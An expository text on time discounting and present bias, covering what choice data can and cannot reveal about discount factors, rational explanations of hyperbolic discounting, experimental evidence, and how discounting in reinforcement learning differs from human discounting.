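Studies of procrastination test whether measured discounting predicts what people do outside the laboratory. *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* found, in a small sample, that people's discounting of effort and reward, estimated from their choices, was associated with how long they took to return administrative forms from home. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* (Zhang and Ma, 2024) followed psychology students who had a semester to complete seven hours of research participation. Those who discounted future rewards more tended to do the work later.

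A learner would have trouble inferring present bias from late work. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, simulated several explanations for the work patterns of 173 students in the same course. A student who discounts exponentially and sees the credit as arriving only at the end of the semester may plan from the start to work late. Another, who discounts effort more steeply than reward, plans to begin in week 2, then in week 4, and keeps postponing. A third waits for an interesting study to sign up for. All three can finish near the deadline, but only the second has changed their mind. Chebolu and Dayan compared the patterns by eye and didn't estimate each student's preferences, so their work shows that the explanations are plausible but not how common each is.

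Asking the students about their plans would help, but it might not show whether they understood their own bias. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models people who underestimate their present bias and attribute its effects to something else, such as a task being unusually unpleasant. They eventually predict their own behavior well, so they appear sophisticated, but they act with more present bias than a sophisticated person would. An algorithm that allowed only for naive and sophisticated people, as the one for Alice and Beth does, would have no correct type to assign them.

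## What choices cannot reveal about utility and discounting

Even if an algorithm's list of types includes the right one, a person's behavior may fit several types equally well. Suppose someone exercises on 40% of days. Exercise takes c units of effort now and brings 2 units of benefit tomorrow. The person has δ = 1 and follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, so they exercise with probability 1/(1 + exp(c − 2β)). Every pair of c and β in which c is 0.405 higher than 2β gives 40%.

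If the person has no present bias, c must be 2.405. The effort then outweighs the benefit, so they are right to stay home most days. If they have β = 0.5, c must be 1.405. Exercise would then leave them 0.595 units better off each time, but they skip it on 60% of days. Exercise reminders from an app would annoy the unbiased person and help the biased one, but no record of daily choices, however long, can show which of them is using the app.

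Any other β also fits, with its own value of c. Exercise is worth the effort only if β is below about 0.8. Published averages for effort and consumption range from 0.75 to about 0.9, so they fall on both sides of that threshold.

The two people choose differently when they decide a day ahead. The effort and the benefit are then both in the future, so β reduces both. The unbiased person still prefers staying home by 0.405 and chooses exercise 40% of the time. The biased person now values exercise at 0.5 × 0.595, or about 0.3, and chooses it 57% of the time. A hundred such choices would usually tell them apart.

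Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its exact value. In this example, same-day choices alone don't identify β, but same-day and advance choices together do.

### Why the data fit any discount function

The exercise example is a simple case of a general result. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't identify the discount factor in economists' standard models of sequential decisions. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much choices leave undetermined in these models.

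In these models, an observer sees a person's circumstances and choices. How often the person chooses an option shows how much more they value it than some reference option. This difference in value is the difference in utility now plus the discounted difference in what comes later. If the observer assumes a discount factor, they can calculate the later part from the person's subsequent behavior and attribute the rest to utility now. A different discount factor gives different utilities but fits the choices equally well.

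Magnac and Thesmar prove that exactly one set of utilities fits the data for each combination of a discount factor, a noise distribution and utilities for the reference option, so the data can't show which combination is correct. In an extreme case that they credit to Charles Manski, a person who plans ahead looks the same as one who ignores the future altogether. Someone who saves every month may be providing for old age, or may enjoy putting money in the bank.

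*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, extends the result to sophisticated people with present bias. For any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities fits the choices if the reference option's utility is assumed to be zero. That assumption is standard, and choice data can't show that it is wrong, but it can change the model's predictions of how people would respond to a new policy.

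### Exclusion restrictions

To separate utility from discounting, economists add an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some circumstance changes the later consequences of a choice but not its immediate utility. Suppose an insurer's bonus sometimes raises the later benefit of exercise from 2 units to 4, while the effort stays the same. On those days the unbiased person exercises 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the person with β = 0.5.

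This identifies β only if the observer knows δ. Someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.5 would behave like someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, with or without the bonus, because both give tomorrow's benefit a weight of βδ = 0.5. The first person is consistent and has good reason to skip ordinary days. Common sense helps here, because hardly anyone cares half as much about tomorrow as about today and only a quarter as much about the day after. For decisions made once a year, however, a low β and a low δ are both believable.

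Separating β from δ takes at least three periods. A person in the first period gives the second a weight of βδ and the third a weight of βδ², so comparing these weights reveals δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show that each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which β and δ are the only unknowns. Two restrictions therefore give two curves, which cross at a limited number of points except in special cases, such as when the curves are identical.

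If there are T periods and the restrictions apply in periods a and b, at most (T − a)(T − b) pairs of β and δ fit the data. If there is no last period, the limit is the square of the number of distinct situations the person can be in. Each pair that fits does so with exactly one set of utilities. The number of pairs can be lower than the limit. In the paper's three-period example, the limit is two but at most one pair fits.

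Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), an earlier paper by Abbring and Daljord, points out that no choice data could contradict a model without them. With two restrictions, the curves may not cross, in which case some assumption must be wrong. An observer can also use the restrictions to test for present bias, by assuming β = 1, finding δ from one equation and checking whether it satisfies the other. If it doesn't, and the restrictions are correct, no consistent discounter could have made both sets of choices.

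But the restrictions are themselves assumptions about utility, which the observer is trying to learn. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov use margarine as an example. Shoppers tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so a farsighted shopper should avoid getting used to an expensive one. A rival brand's price today helps predict later prices, but presumably doesn't affect how much someone enjoys the tub they are buying. It would affect the enjoyment of a shopper who likes having found the cheapest tub. An earlier analysis of the same purchases, which assumed no present bias, estimated δ at 0.41 per week. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away has less than 3% of its immediate value, which suggests that many shoppers don't think about future prices at all.

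### Why β and δ are hard to separate in practice

Even when β and δ are both identified, estimates of them can be poor because they appear in the equations almost entirely as the product βδ. Only the term weighted by βδ² depends on them in a different way, and in real samples it tends to be correlated with the other terms.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated a million people choosing over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. When they used each of 100 samples of choices instead, the estimates spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4, which also passes through β = 1 (no present bias) and δ = 0.4. A model without present bias, fitted to simulated people of the same kind, gave a δ of 0.40. A system that learned preferences with that model would fit the choices well but classify the people as consistent and very impatient.

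### People who don't foresee their bias

Naive people raise a further difficulty because their later behavior doesn't reveal what they had expected to do, as a sophisticated person's does. Fang and Wang's 2015 study of mammograms included a proof that exclusion restrictions identify β, δ and the degree of naivete together. Abbring and Daljord replied in 2020 that the study's main result has no bearing on whether the model is identified, and that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest that the model may still be identified, but their own proof covers only sophisticated people.

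Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, avoid part of the problem by asking people what they expect. Their study of bed nets in rural Odisha, India, uses two exclusion restrictions. The first is that a household's beliefs about how its circumstances will change affect what a net is worth later but not its utility now. The second is that answers to questions about time preference, which imperfectly indicate whether a household is consistent, naive or sophisticated, have no other connection with its choices. These restrictions identify the share of each type, as well as β and δ for sophisticated households and, with further assumptions, for naive ones.

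Mahajan and colleagues estimate that about a third of households are consistent, half are naive and a sixth are sophisticated. Their preferred estimates of β are 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. Taken literally, the first estimate means that a naive household would pay at most 6 rupees now to avoid 100 rupees' worth of harm later. Both estimates are well below even the 0.281 that Reddinger found for immediate, certain work, so they may include something besides present bias. The method assumes that unobserved influences don't last from one period to the next. A family that stays in debt for months would violate this assumption, and its reluctance to buy a net could look like present bias. The researchers note that including many observed circumstances in the model reduces this problem.

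### Work finished just before a deadline

People often take last-minute work as a sign of present bias. The simulations of psychology students described earlier showed that other motives can produce it too, and *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves a stronger result. In its model, a person has to finish a task by a deadline, and the task's unpleasantness varies randomly from day to day. The person might put it off because of present bias, or because tomorrow might be easier.

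In this model, the chance that a person does the task on a given day, if they haven't done it yet, never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever their β and δ. Heidhues and Strack prove that, conversely, any pattern of chances that never falls is consistent with any β and δ, given a suitable distribution of daily effort, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. The timing of the work therefore provides no information about β or δ.

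In one example, a person has 30 days to pay a parking fine. Someone without present bias and a sophisticated person with β = 0.8 can face slightly different distributions of effort and still behave almost identically. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. If they reach the last day without having paid, both have about a 73% chance of paying.

Researchers usually estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the distribution of effort, but the estimate then depends on that shape. Heidhues and Strack consider a person with no present bias whose daily payoff from doing the task is equally likely to be anywhere within a range. An analyst knows the exact chance of finishing on each of five days, the mean and variance of the payoffs, and δ. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the best-fitting β is 0.82. A logistic distribution, which corresponds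 to the Boltzmann rule, gives 0.76, and an extreme-value distribution gives 0.56. The normal distribution fits so closely that the analyst would have no reason to suspect a mistake. In a variant with a naive person whose β was 0.9, observing more days eventually made the estimates worse.

Seeing how people's behavior changes after each of a series of deadlines may still not be enough to identify present bias. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) uses numerical examples based on New York parking tickets, whose penalties grow in steps. Lowering β from 1 to 0.8 made people less likely to pay on any given day, but narrowing the range of possible effort by about a quarter almost restored the original pattern. The two cases could be told apart with enough data and the right shape for the distribution, but the differences were too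 small to be useful in practice.

Present bias may still be common among people who work at the last minute, but measuring it requires other evidence.

### When the learner already knows the discount function

Suppose a learner already knows that the person who exercises on 40% of days has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, but doesn't know the effort or the benefit. An effort of 1.405 and a benefit of 2 fit the record, but so do an effort of 0.405 and no benefit. The long-run self would exercise in the first case but not in the second.

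Knowing β doesn't settle this, because a unit of later benefit offsets only half a unit of effort when the person chooses, but a whole unit in the long-run self's view. Without present bias, the same ambiguity would be harmless. The learner still couldn't tell an effort of 2.405 with a benefit of 2 from an effort of 0.405 with no benefit, but exercise would leave the person worse off by 0.405 in both cases.

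Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend only on the differences in value between the options available at each point, so a learner can't detect any change to the rewards that leaves these differences the same. Such changes are harmless if the learner plans with the person's own discount function, but they can matter if it uses a different one.

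Skalse and Abate show that in almost any environment where people's actions affect what happens next, for any reward function, some other reward function would lead a hyperbolic discounter to behave in exactly the same way but have a different best policy under exponential discounting. This is true of naive, sophisticated and resolute people. The exception is when the two discount functions give the same weight to the next step, but even then the problem arises in some environments unless the functions also agree at every longer delay that can occur. Unlimited data from one environment therefore wouldn't generally let a learner work out what a hyperbolic discounter should do if they discounted exponentially.

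The theorems show that a rival reward function exists, but it may not be believable. Most people know that exercise has some benefit, and a learner could start with that knowledge, much as the Bayesian algorithm for Alice and Beth started with limits on the utilities. The learner could also observe the person in other situations. If it saw them choose between the benefit by itself and something of known value, it could infer the value of the benefit directly.

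### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer a person's preferences by choosing the simplest theory that fits their behavior, as scientists often do when several theories fit equally well. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns rewards into behavior, biases included. Like Shah and colleagues, they start from the fact that any rewards fit any behavior if the planner can be anything.

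Three explanations of a person's behavior are especially simple. The person may want nothing and just behave as they do. They may want to do exactly what they do and always succeed. Or they may want to do the opposite and always fail. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and these three need almost nothing more. An account that people would find reasonable also has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the reasonable account is always longer, but their examples make it plausible.

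Reversing both a reward function and its planner also makes a program only slightly longer. An account in which someone likes exercise and pursues it sensibly is therefore about as simple as one in which they hate exercise and are very bad at avoiding it. To choose between them, a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

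The paper acknowledges the objection that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that some languages would make the reasonable account the shortest. But such a language would have the answer built into it. A better reply is that fairly weak assumptions may be enough. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions, which a learner could in principle be given. They also call an early version of Shah and colleagues' work, which started by assuming that people are roughly rational, a promising first try.

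The most extreme explanations matter less for present bias. A model with β between 0 and 1 already rules out a person who pursues the opposite of what they want. The explanation that people want exactly what they do is harder to dismiss, because the smart pantry inferred just that from the empty bags. Simplicity also slightly favors β = 1 in the exercise example, since a model without present bias has one fewer parameter.

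### Data that help

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov conclude that researchers should look for preference reversals more directly, as laboratory studies do. Even a reversal shows present bias only if the person's tastes are the same on all the dates.

Asking what people would pay can also help. Heidhues and Strack consider an analyst who can measure, on each day, how much a sophisticated person would pay to keep the task open. Someone who is waiting for an easier day has less to gain as the days run out, so this amount drops quickly near the deadline. It drops more slowly for someone who just wants to put the work off. In their example of a person without present bias, five days of such data were consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the analyst knew that δ was 1. Twenty days gave a precise β if the analyst knew δ, but a β of 0.84 still fit if the analyst didn't.

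Demand for commitment is more direct evidence of inconsistency, though the gym contracts showed how unreliable it can be. In Odisha, naive households were more likely than sophisticated ones to buy a contract that bundled the net with two later insecticide treatments. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated person with strong present bias never wants a shorter deadline, because a longer one gives them more chances of a day when the task is easy.

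A learner may not need to know β if it can observe choices made in advance. In the case where the learner didn't know the effort or the benefit, the person with an effort of 1.405 and a benefit of 2 would choose exercise 57% of the time if asked a day ahead. The person with an effort of 0.405 and no benefit would choose it 45% of the time. β reduces the later effort and the later benefit by the same proportion, so it can't change which is larger. If someone chooses exercise in advance more than half the time, their long-run self favors it, whatever their β. This inference requires that the choice really counts, that the noise is equally likely to push either way, and that the person doesn't expect to learn anything relevant overnight. The last condition fails in Strack and Taubinsky's snack example, where people didn't yet know whether they would feel gorged.

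## Whether hyperbolic discounting is a mistake or a response to uncertainty

People can have many good reasons to revise a plan. Biologists and economists have described several kinds of uncertainty under which a reasonable person would discount hyperbolically. Under some of these, the person would also switch from a later, larger reward to a sooner, smaller one. A learner that interprets such choices as present bias will correct people who have made no mistake.

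### A reward that might disappear

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives two examples of rewards that may be lost during a delay: an animal's stored food may be stolen, and a lender may never be repaid. If the risk of loss has a constant rate λ per day, the reward survives for t days with probability e^(−λt), so someone who cares only about the expected reward will discount exponentially.

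In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens if the person doesn't know the rate. Suppose they think low rates are likelier than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The weight they give to a reward after a delay t is the chance of survival averaged over all possible rates:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

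This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens because a reward that survives for a long time probably had a low rate of loss. At a known rate of 0.2 per day, a reward has a 0.25% chance of lasting 30 days. If 0.2 is the average of the possible rates, the chance is 14%, and nearly all of it comes from rates below 0.1.

Other beliefs about the rate produce other curves, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) illustrates. *Why wait?* (2026) describes a family of curves that runs from the hyperbola to the exponential as the person becomes more certain of the rate.

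It is tempting to conclude that this explains preference reversals, but it doesn't. If the reward is still there after s days, high rates have become less likely. By Bayes' rule, the person's beliefs again follow an exponential distribution, now with the lower mean k/(1 + ks). (Schultheis and colleagues give the same kind of update for a broader family of distributions.) A reward t days further on now has the weight

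1/(1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)) = D(s + t)/D(s).

The weight of every dated reward has been divided by the same number, D(s), so their ranking hasn't changed.

With k = 0.2, this person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only about $91.70 to them today. They also plan to wait for $110 in 31 days instead of taking $100 in 30. If both payments are still on offer on day 30, their estimate of the daily risk has fallen from 0.2 to 0.029. The $110 is then worth about $106.90 to them, so they wait. They never reverse a decision, even though their first two choices look like the standard evidence of present bias.

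Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, trace the confusion to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting." Sozou compared two different choices made at the same time, whereas a preference reversal is a change in one choice as time passes. Dasgupta and Maskin add that the person in Sozou's model should become more determined to keep to the plan. Strictly, though, the later payment is worth 7% more than the earlier one on both dates, because the original plan already allowed for what the person would learn by waiting.

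The explanation also requires people to distrust delayed rewards a lot. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow for this reason must think there is at least a 9% chance that they won't get the $110. That much doubt is believable for berries on a bush but less so for a payment from a university. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates two assumptions behind Sozou's account. One is that people's estimate of the chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The other is that they value the reward at its size times that chance, with no dislike of waiting itself. Researchers can test both by asking people how likely they think each payment is.

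Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, emphasizes a simpler difference between a reward in hand, which is certain, and a promised one, which is not. A student may distrust an experimenter today but willingly wait another week if the experimenter turns up with the money four weeks later. This student also keeps to the plan. But if people value certainty for its own sake, their preferences can actually reverse. A month ahead, $100 and $110 are both promises, but on day 30 the $100 becomes certain and therefore more attractive.

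### Good reasons to abandon a plan

Dasgupta and Maskin attribute preference reversals to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 2, and the blackberries are worth 13 and should ripen on day 5. Each fruit has a 20% chance of ripening early, on day 1. There is also a 10% chance each day that crows will eat everything.

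At the start, the blackberries are worth 13 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵) = 8.5 and the raspberries 8.3, so the bird watches the blackberries. If it finds on day 1 that neither fruit has ripened, the raspberries are only a day away and worth 9, while the blackberries are still worth 8.5, so the bird should switch. Both fruits are a day closer, but the blackberries can no longer ripen four days early, while the raspberries have lost only the chance of ripening one day early. The bird gains from being able to switch, so it has no reason to want a commitment device.

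The result depends on how the uncertainty works. If the raspberries were the only fruit that could ripen early, a day without ripe fruit would make them less attractive, and the bird would have no such reason to switch to them.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has given animals urges that suit the usual kind of uncertainty. These urges would mislead an animal whenever the timing of rewards is fixed, as it was in experiments with pigeons in the 1970s. The pigeons chose between a little food soon and more food later, and could change their choice before the food came. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to change. Few used this key at first, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller reward. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that these pigeons had learned to block an urge that was losing them food. But a pigeon with plain present bias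 might learn the same thing, so the experiments don't show where the urge came from.

People also give up on waits of unknown length. In *Rational temporal predictions can underlie apparent failures to delay gratification*, Kable discusses dieters who quit, smokers who relapse and people who stop using their gym memberships. Economists usually attribute such failures to naive present bias. McGuire and Kable offer another explanation in work from 2012 and 2013, which Gabaix and Laibson (2022) summarize in *Myopia and Discounting*. If a reward hasn't come after a while, the person may reasonably infer that it is unlikely to come soon.

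Suppose someone starts a diet that they think has a 50% chance of working. If it works, they have a one-in-three chance each week of seeing a result. After four weeks without one, the chance that the diet works has fallen to 16%. They may quit although they care about their health as much as ever. Waiting makes the dieter less confident of the reward because it hasn't arrived, whereas in Sozou's account waiting makes a person more confident because the reward has survived. The dieter's growing doubt can't explain why someone gives up $110 that they know will come tomorrow.

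A person's patience may also vary from day to day. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose discount factor is drawn at random each period. The borrowers know this will happen, and their preferences are time-consistent because they never change their minds about what they should do at each level of patience.

Such a person can look present-biased on average. Suppose that their weight on tomorrow is 0.9 on 60% of days and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.94. If they have to decide well in advance, they choose $110 over getting $100 a day earlier, since 110 × 0.94 = 103.4. If they decide on the day the $100 is available, they take it 60% of the time, because 110 × 0.9 is only 99. Whenever they change their mind, they switch to the sooner reward. But they wouldn't want to be held to the plan, because choosing on the day is worth 104 on average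 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 110), compared with 103.4 for the plan.

The two models can lead to opposite judgments about the same loan. Research on present bias has found that lenders offer good terms for early repayment and penalize late repayment, and that borrowers who repay late end up borrowing too much. Chatterjee and Garrett's model also produces penalties for spending early, but it often implies that borrowers spend too late. If borrowers correctly understand how their patience varies, a regulator facing the same constraints as lenders can't make them better off. In the limiting case where borrowers are sure they will be patient and never are, they behave exactly like fully naive people with present bias.

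### Errors that look like impatience

In the explanations so far, people respond sensibly to what they know. Hyperbolic choices can also come from not seeing the future clearly. Gabaix and Laibson assume that people are perfectly patient but forecast later rewards with some error, and that the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible forecaster who knows this gives less weight to a vague impression and more to the average reward of that type. If that average is zero, a reward truly worth u seems on average to be worth

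u/(1 + kt),

where k is now the variance that the error gains each day, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. The formula is hyperbolic again, although the person doesn't discount at all.

In one of their examples, a driver sees a distant pothole and could avoid it at a cost of 2. Hitting it would cost 4, but most potholes cost only about 1, and this one is hard to judge from so far away. With their numbers, the driver on average expects a cost of 1.3, and so drives on and hits it. Someone who assumed the driver had perfect foresight might infer that the driver doesn't care about the future.

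This can produce preference reversals. While two rewards are both far off, the person's impressions of them are about equally vague, so they usually choose the larger. Once the smaller reward is immediate, they know exactly what it is worth, but the later one still seems smaller than it is. An observer who knew the true values would prefer the original plan, as with present bias. But the person would see no point in a commitment device, because they expect to know more when the time comes.

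One of the account's distinctive predictions is that people should be more patient when they have relevant experience, more time to think or more at stake. Gabaix and Laibson cite some support for this. In one experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing up some work chose more patiently. In another, monkeys discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same choice took the form of foraging. A stranger prediction is that some events should seem more attractive the further off they are. If trips to a city are usually pleasant, a dull trip will seem better when it is far off, because the forecast then relies more on the average trip.

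People may also find the arithmetic of delay too hard. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. Participants valued payments such as "$50 in 12 months" and payments such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times, paid immediately. The reduced payment is worth $30.64, however patient a person is.

In a 2024 version of the paper, participants also valued the shrunken payments hyperbolically. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. The fall in apparent impatience over longer delays was 86% as strong as with real delays. A standard estimate of β from the shrunken payments was 0.85, though the task involved no choice between present and future. People who made larger errors with these payments also tended to discount real delays in a similar way (a correlation of 0.34). Most of the hyperbolic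 pattern disappeared among participants who were sure of their answers and gave the same answer twice.

The choices involving delay were mostly hypothetical, but a version with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results. Complexity seems to explain much of the discount curve over months and years, but not the small extra preference for immediate money. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, participants became more patient, and their annual discounting fell by about 4 percentage points. The equivalent change to the shrunken payments had the opposite effect, and the shift with real delays was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers.

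### Asking the same people again

The person in Sozou's model and a present-biased person give the same answers on the first day, so a researcher has to question them again later to tell them apart. Halevy did this with 117 economics students. He found the smallest payment in one week that each student would accept instead of $100 now, and the smallest payment in five weeks that they would accept instead of $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the $100 in the second choice was available immediately, he asked about that choice again.

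Comparing the three answers in pairs tests three properties. If preferences are stationary, the two answers on the first day match. If they are time-invariant, the two answers about immediate money match. If they are time-consistent, the plan matches the later choice. Any two of these properties imply the third. Researchers who infer inconsistency from first-day answers are therefore assuming time invariance, which means that the person will treat immediate money the same way next month.

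| Students' answers | Number of students | Of these, in the direction of present bias |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 41 | |
| First-day answers differed, but the plan held | 15 | 8 |
| Same answer about immediate money both times, but a different plan | 12 | 3 |
| First-day answers the same, but a different answer later | 25 | 18 |
| All three different | 24 | 16 changed toward the immediate payment |

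Stable hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts the third row, a shift toward the immediate payment, and only three students fit that pattern. Sozou's account predicts the second row, more impatience about immediate money, and eight students fit that one. Neither account fits the data well. In a further experiment with 59 students, five fit stable present bias and one fit Sozou's account.

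Nearly half of the 117 students kept exactly to their plans, and 60% kept to them within $1. Of the 61 who changed, 37 became less patient, which is not clearly different from an even split. Halevy suspects that some of these 37 were short of cash, since 18 had chosen every immediate payment on at least one of the lists. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, likewise found systematic changes in individuals' discounting when measuring it repeatedly. Such changes fit patience that varies randomly or changing circumstances better than a fixed discount function. But present bias is weakest for money, so these results are weaker evidence about snacks and chores.

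Sozou's account has more difficulty explaining choices about work. In the Berkeley experiment, participants planned transcription tasks and then wanted to do fewer when the day came, although his account predicts that they would keep to their plans. Halevy objects that they made the plans in a laboratory and revised them online, so the setting had changed as well as the date.

The participants may also have learned something between making the plan and doing the work. Strack and Taubinsky consider similar data, in which people plan to do half of a job on the first day and then do 45% of it. If the disutility of work grows with the square of the amount, the usual assumptions about what people learn and when give a β of 0.82. Other assumptions fit the data equally well and give values from 0.56 to 1.53. They prove that, in a broad class of such experiments, only a reversal that happens every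 time would contradict time consistency. Real people don't reverse their choices that reliably.

One way around this, included in the version Strack and Taubinsky published in 2026, is to measure choices against something whose value stays the same. Suppose someone says on Monday that they would do an hour of dull work on Friday for $12, payable in two months. On Friday they might ask for $8 if the day is quiet and $16 if it is busy. If they are time-consistent and forecast correctly, their Friday prices should average $12. An average of $14 would suggest a β of about 0.86, because the mix of quiet and busy days can't raise the average by itself.

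Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, which offered various wages for work on different dates, comes close to this test, and Strack and Taubinsky consider the necessary assumption plausible there. Its β estimate of 0.83 is therefore some of the best evidence that people don't just respond to new information. It doesn't rule out that people overestimate how free they will be, or that their patience changes so much that the value they place on the distant money changes too. Noisy forecasts could also make people treat present and future work differently. In Gabaix and Laibson's main case, however, this difference should grow gradually with the delay, whereas Augenblick and Rabin found about the same difference between the present and every later date. Noisy forecasts could explain this only if people find tomorrow's tedium about as hard to picture as next month's.

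Demand for commitment is also hard to explain on these accounts. A person who expects only to learn something useful has no reason to pay for fewer options, yet some smokers staked their cigarette money on quitting. Gabaix and Laibson reply that few people buy pure commitment devices in ordinary markets. The gym contracts also showed that some apparent demand for commitment is demand for something else. Even so, the smokers' deposits are hard to explain without some conflict between the acting self and the long-run self.

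### Telling the explanations apart

The table gives the pattern each explanation predicts in its simplest form. More than one may apply to the same person.

| Explanation | Does the person abandon plans? | Would they pay for commitment? | What would help identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward might vanish | No | No | A credible guarantee makes them more patient |
| The reward might come early | Yes | Only after learning that the dates are fixed | They learn to avoid switching when dates are fixed |
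| The wait has no known end | Yes, after a disappointing wait | No | They persist if they learn that the end is near |
| Patience varies at random | On some days | No | The same person is sometimes more patient than expected |
| Forecasts are noisy | Yes | No | Experience and time to think make them more patient |
| The calculation is too hard | Only through inconsistent errors | No | The same errors appear without any delay |
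| Present bias | Yes, when the reward becomes immediate | Yes, if they foresee it and the device is worth the price | Guarantees and information don't remove the reversal |

A learner that corrects a reasonable response to uncertainty can do harm. Suppose a worker takes $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow because they correctly think there is a one-in-six chance that their employer won't pay. The later payment is worth $91.67 on average. An assistant that mistook this choice for present bias and arranged for the worker to wait would cost them an average of $8.33 each time. Similarly, a diet app that kept reminding someone of their original goal would be unhelpful if four weeks of evidence had shown them that the diet didn't work.

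Treating an error as a preference also does harm. A self-driving car that learned from Gabaix and Laibson's driver would treat potholes as hardly worth avoiding, and would accept a loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 2. Correcting for present bias would also be wrong. The driver needs a better view of the road rather than a penalty for failing to brake, and a saver confused by compound interest needs to see the total worked out rather than have the account locked.

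A learner that can't yet tell which explanation applies could start with steps that do little harm under any of them. The smart pantry could state delivery dates clearly, meet them, and remind the owner how they felt after the last large bag of Doritos. If the owner still orders small bags in advance and asks for large ones only when they could eat them at once, present bias becomes more plausible, and it makes sense to offer a lock on the cupboard.

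## Discounting in reinforcement learning compared with human discounting

Software that acts on a person's preferences often also discounts future rewards. A reinforcement learning program, called an agent, usually gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, typically close to 1, and is unrelated to the γ in the effort experiments. This is exponential discounting with γ in place of δ. Engineers mostly choose γ for reasons other than how much someone cares about the future, though the shared formula makes it easy to misread γ as a measure of that.

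### What γ is for

An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite total reward under many policies, which would leave no way to rank them. If the reward at each step is at most 1, discounting with a factor γ keeps the total at or below 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

γ can also stand for the chance that a task continues. As *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* explains, discounting by γ gives every policy the same value as not discounting but facing a 1 − γ chance of termination at each step. Schultheis and colleagues add that discounting favors short paths, which save time and energy.

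1/(1 − γ) also roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. A shorter horizon can improve decisions even when distant rewards matter, because estimates of distant rewards tend to be poor. Suppose route A pays 3 units at once plus 0.50 units every step, and route B pays 0.48 units every step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 53 units for A and 48 for B. An agent that wrongly estimates B's reward at 0.55 units per step will calculate a total of 55 for B and choose it over A. With γ = 0.9, the same agent will choose A, with a total of 8 against 5.5 for B, because the error builds up over about 10 steps instead of 100. A γ near 1 can also make learning slow and unstable, according to research cited in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026).

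One Atari-playing agent has γ = 0.99 and acts once every four frames. Its horizon is therefore about seven seconds of play, and a point scored a minute from now has about 0.01% of the weight of a point scored now. Presumably no human player discounts points that steeply, and the agent's developers don't suggest that anyone does. They chose this γ because the agent learns to play well with it.

Finance is a partial exception, because a discount factor there can be today's market price of a dollar paid later. But that price reflects interest rates, which need not match how a particular person feels about waiting.

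### Why the Bellman equation needs exponential discounting

Exponential discounting also makes learning much easier. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which in its simplest form is

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of the best plan from situation s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the situation that follows. The agent needs only the next reward and an estimate of V(s′), so it doesn't have to examine the whole future.

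This works because, for a series of rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂).

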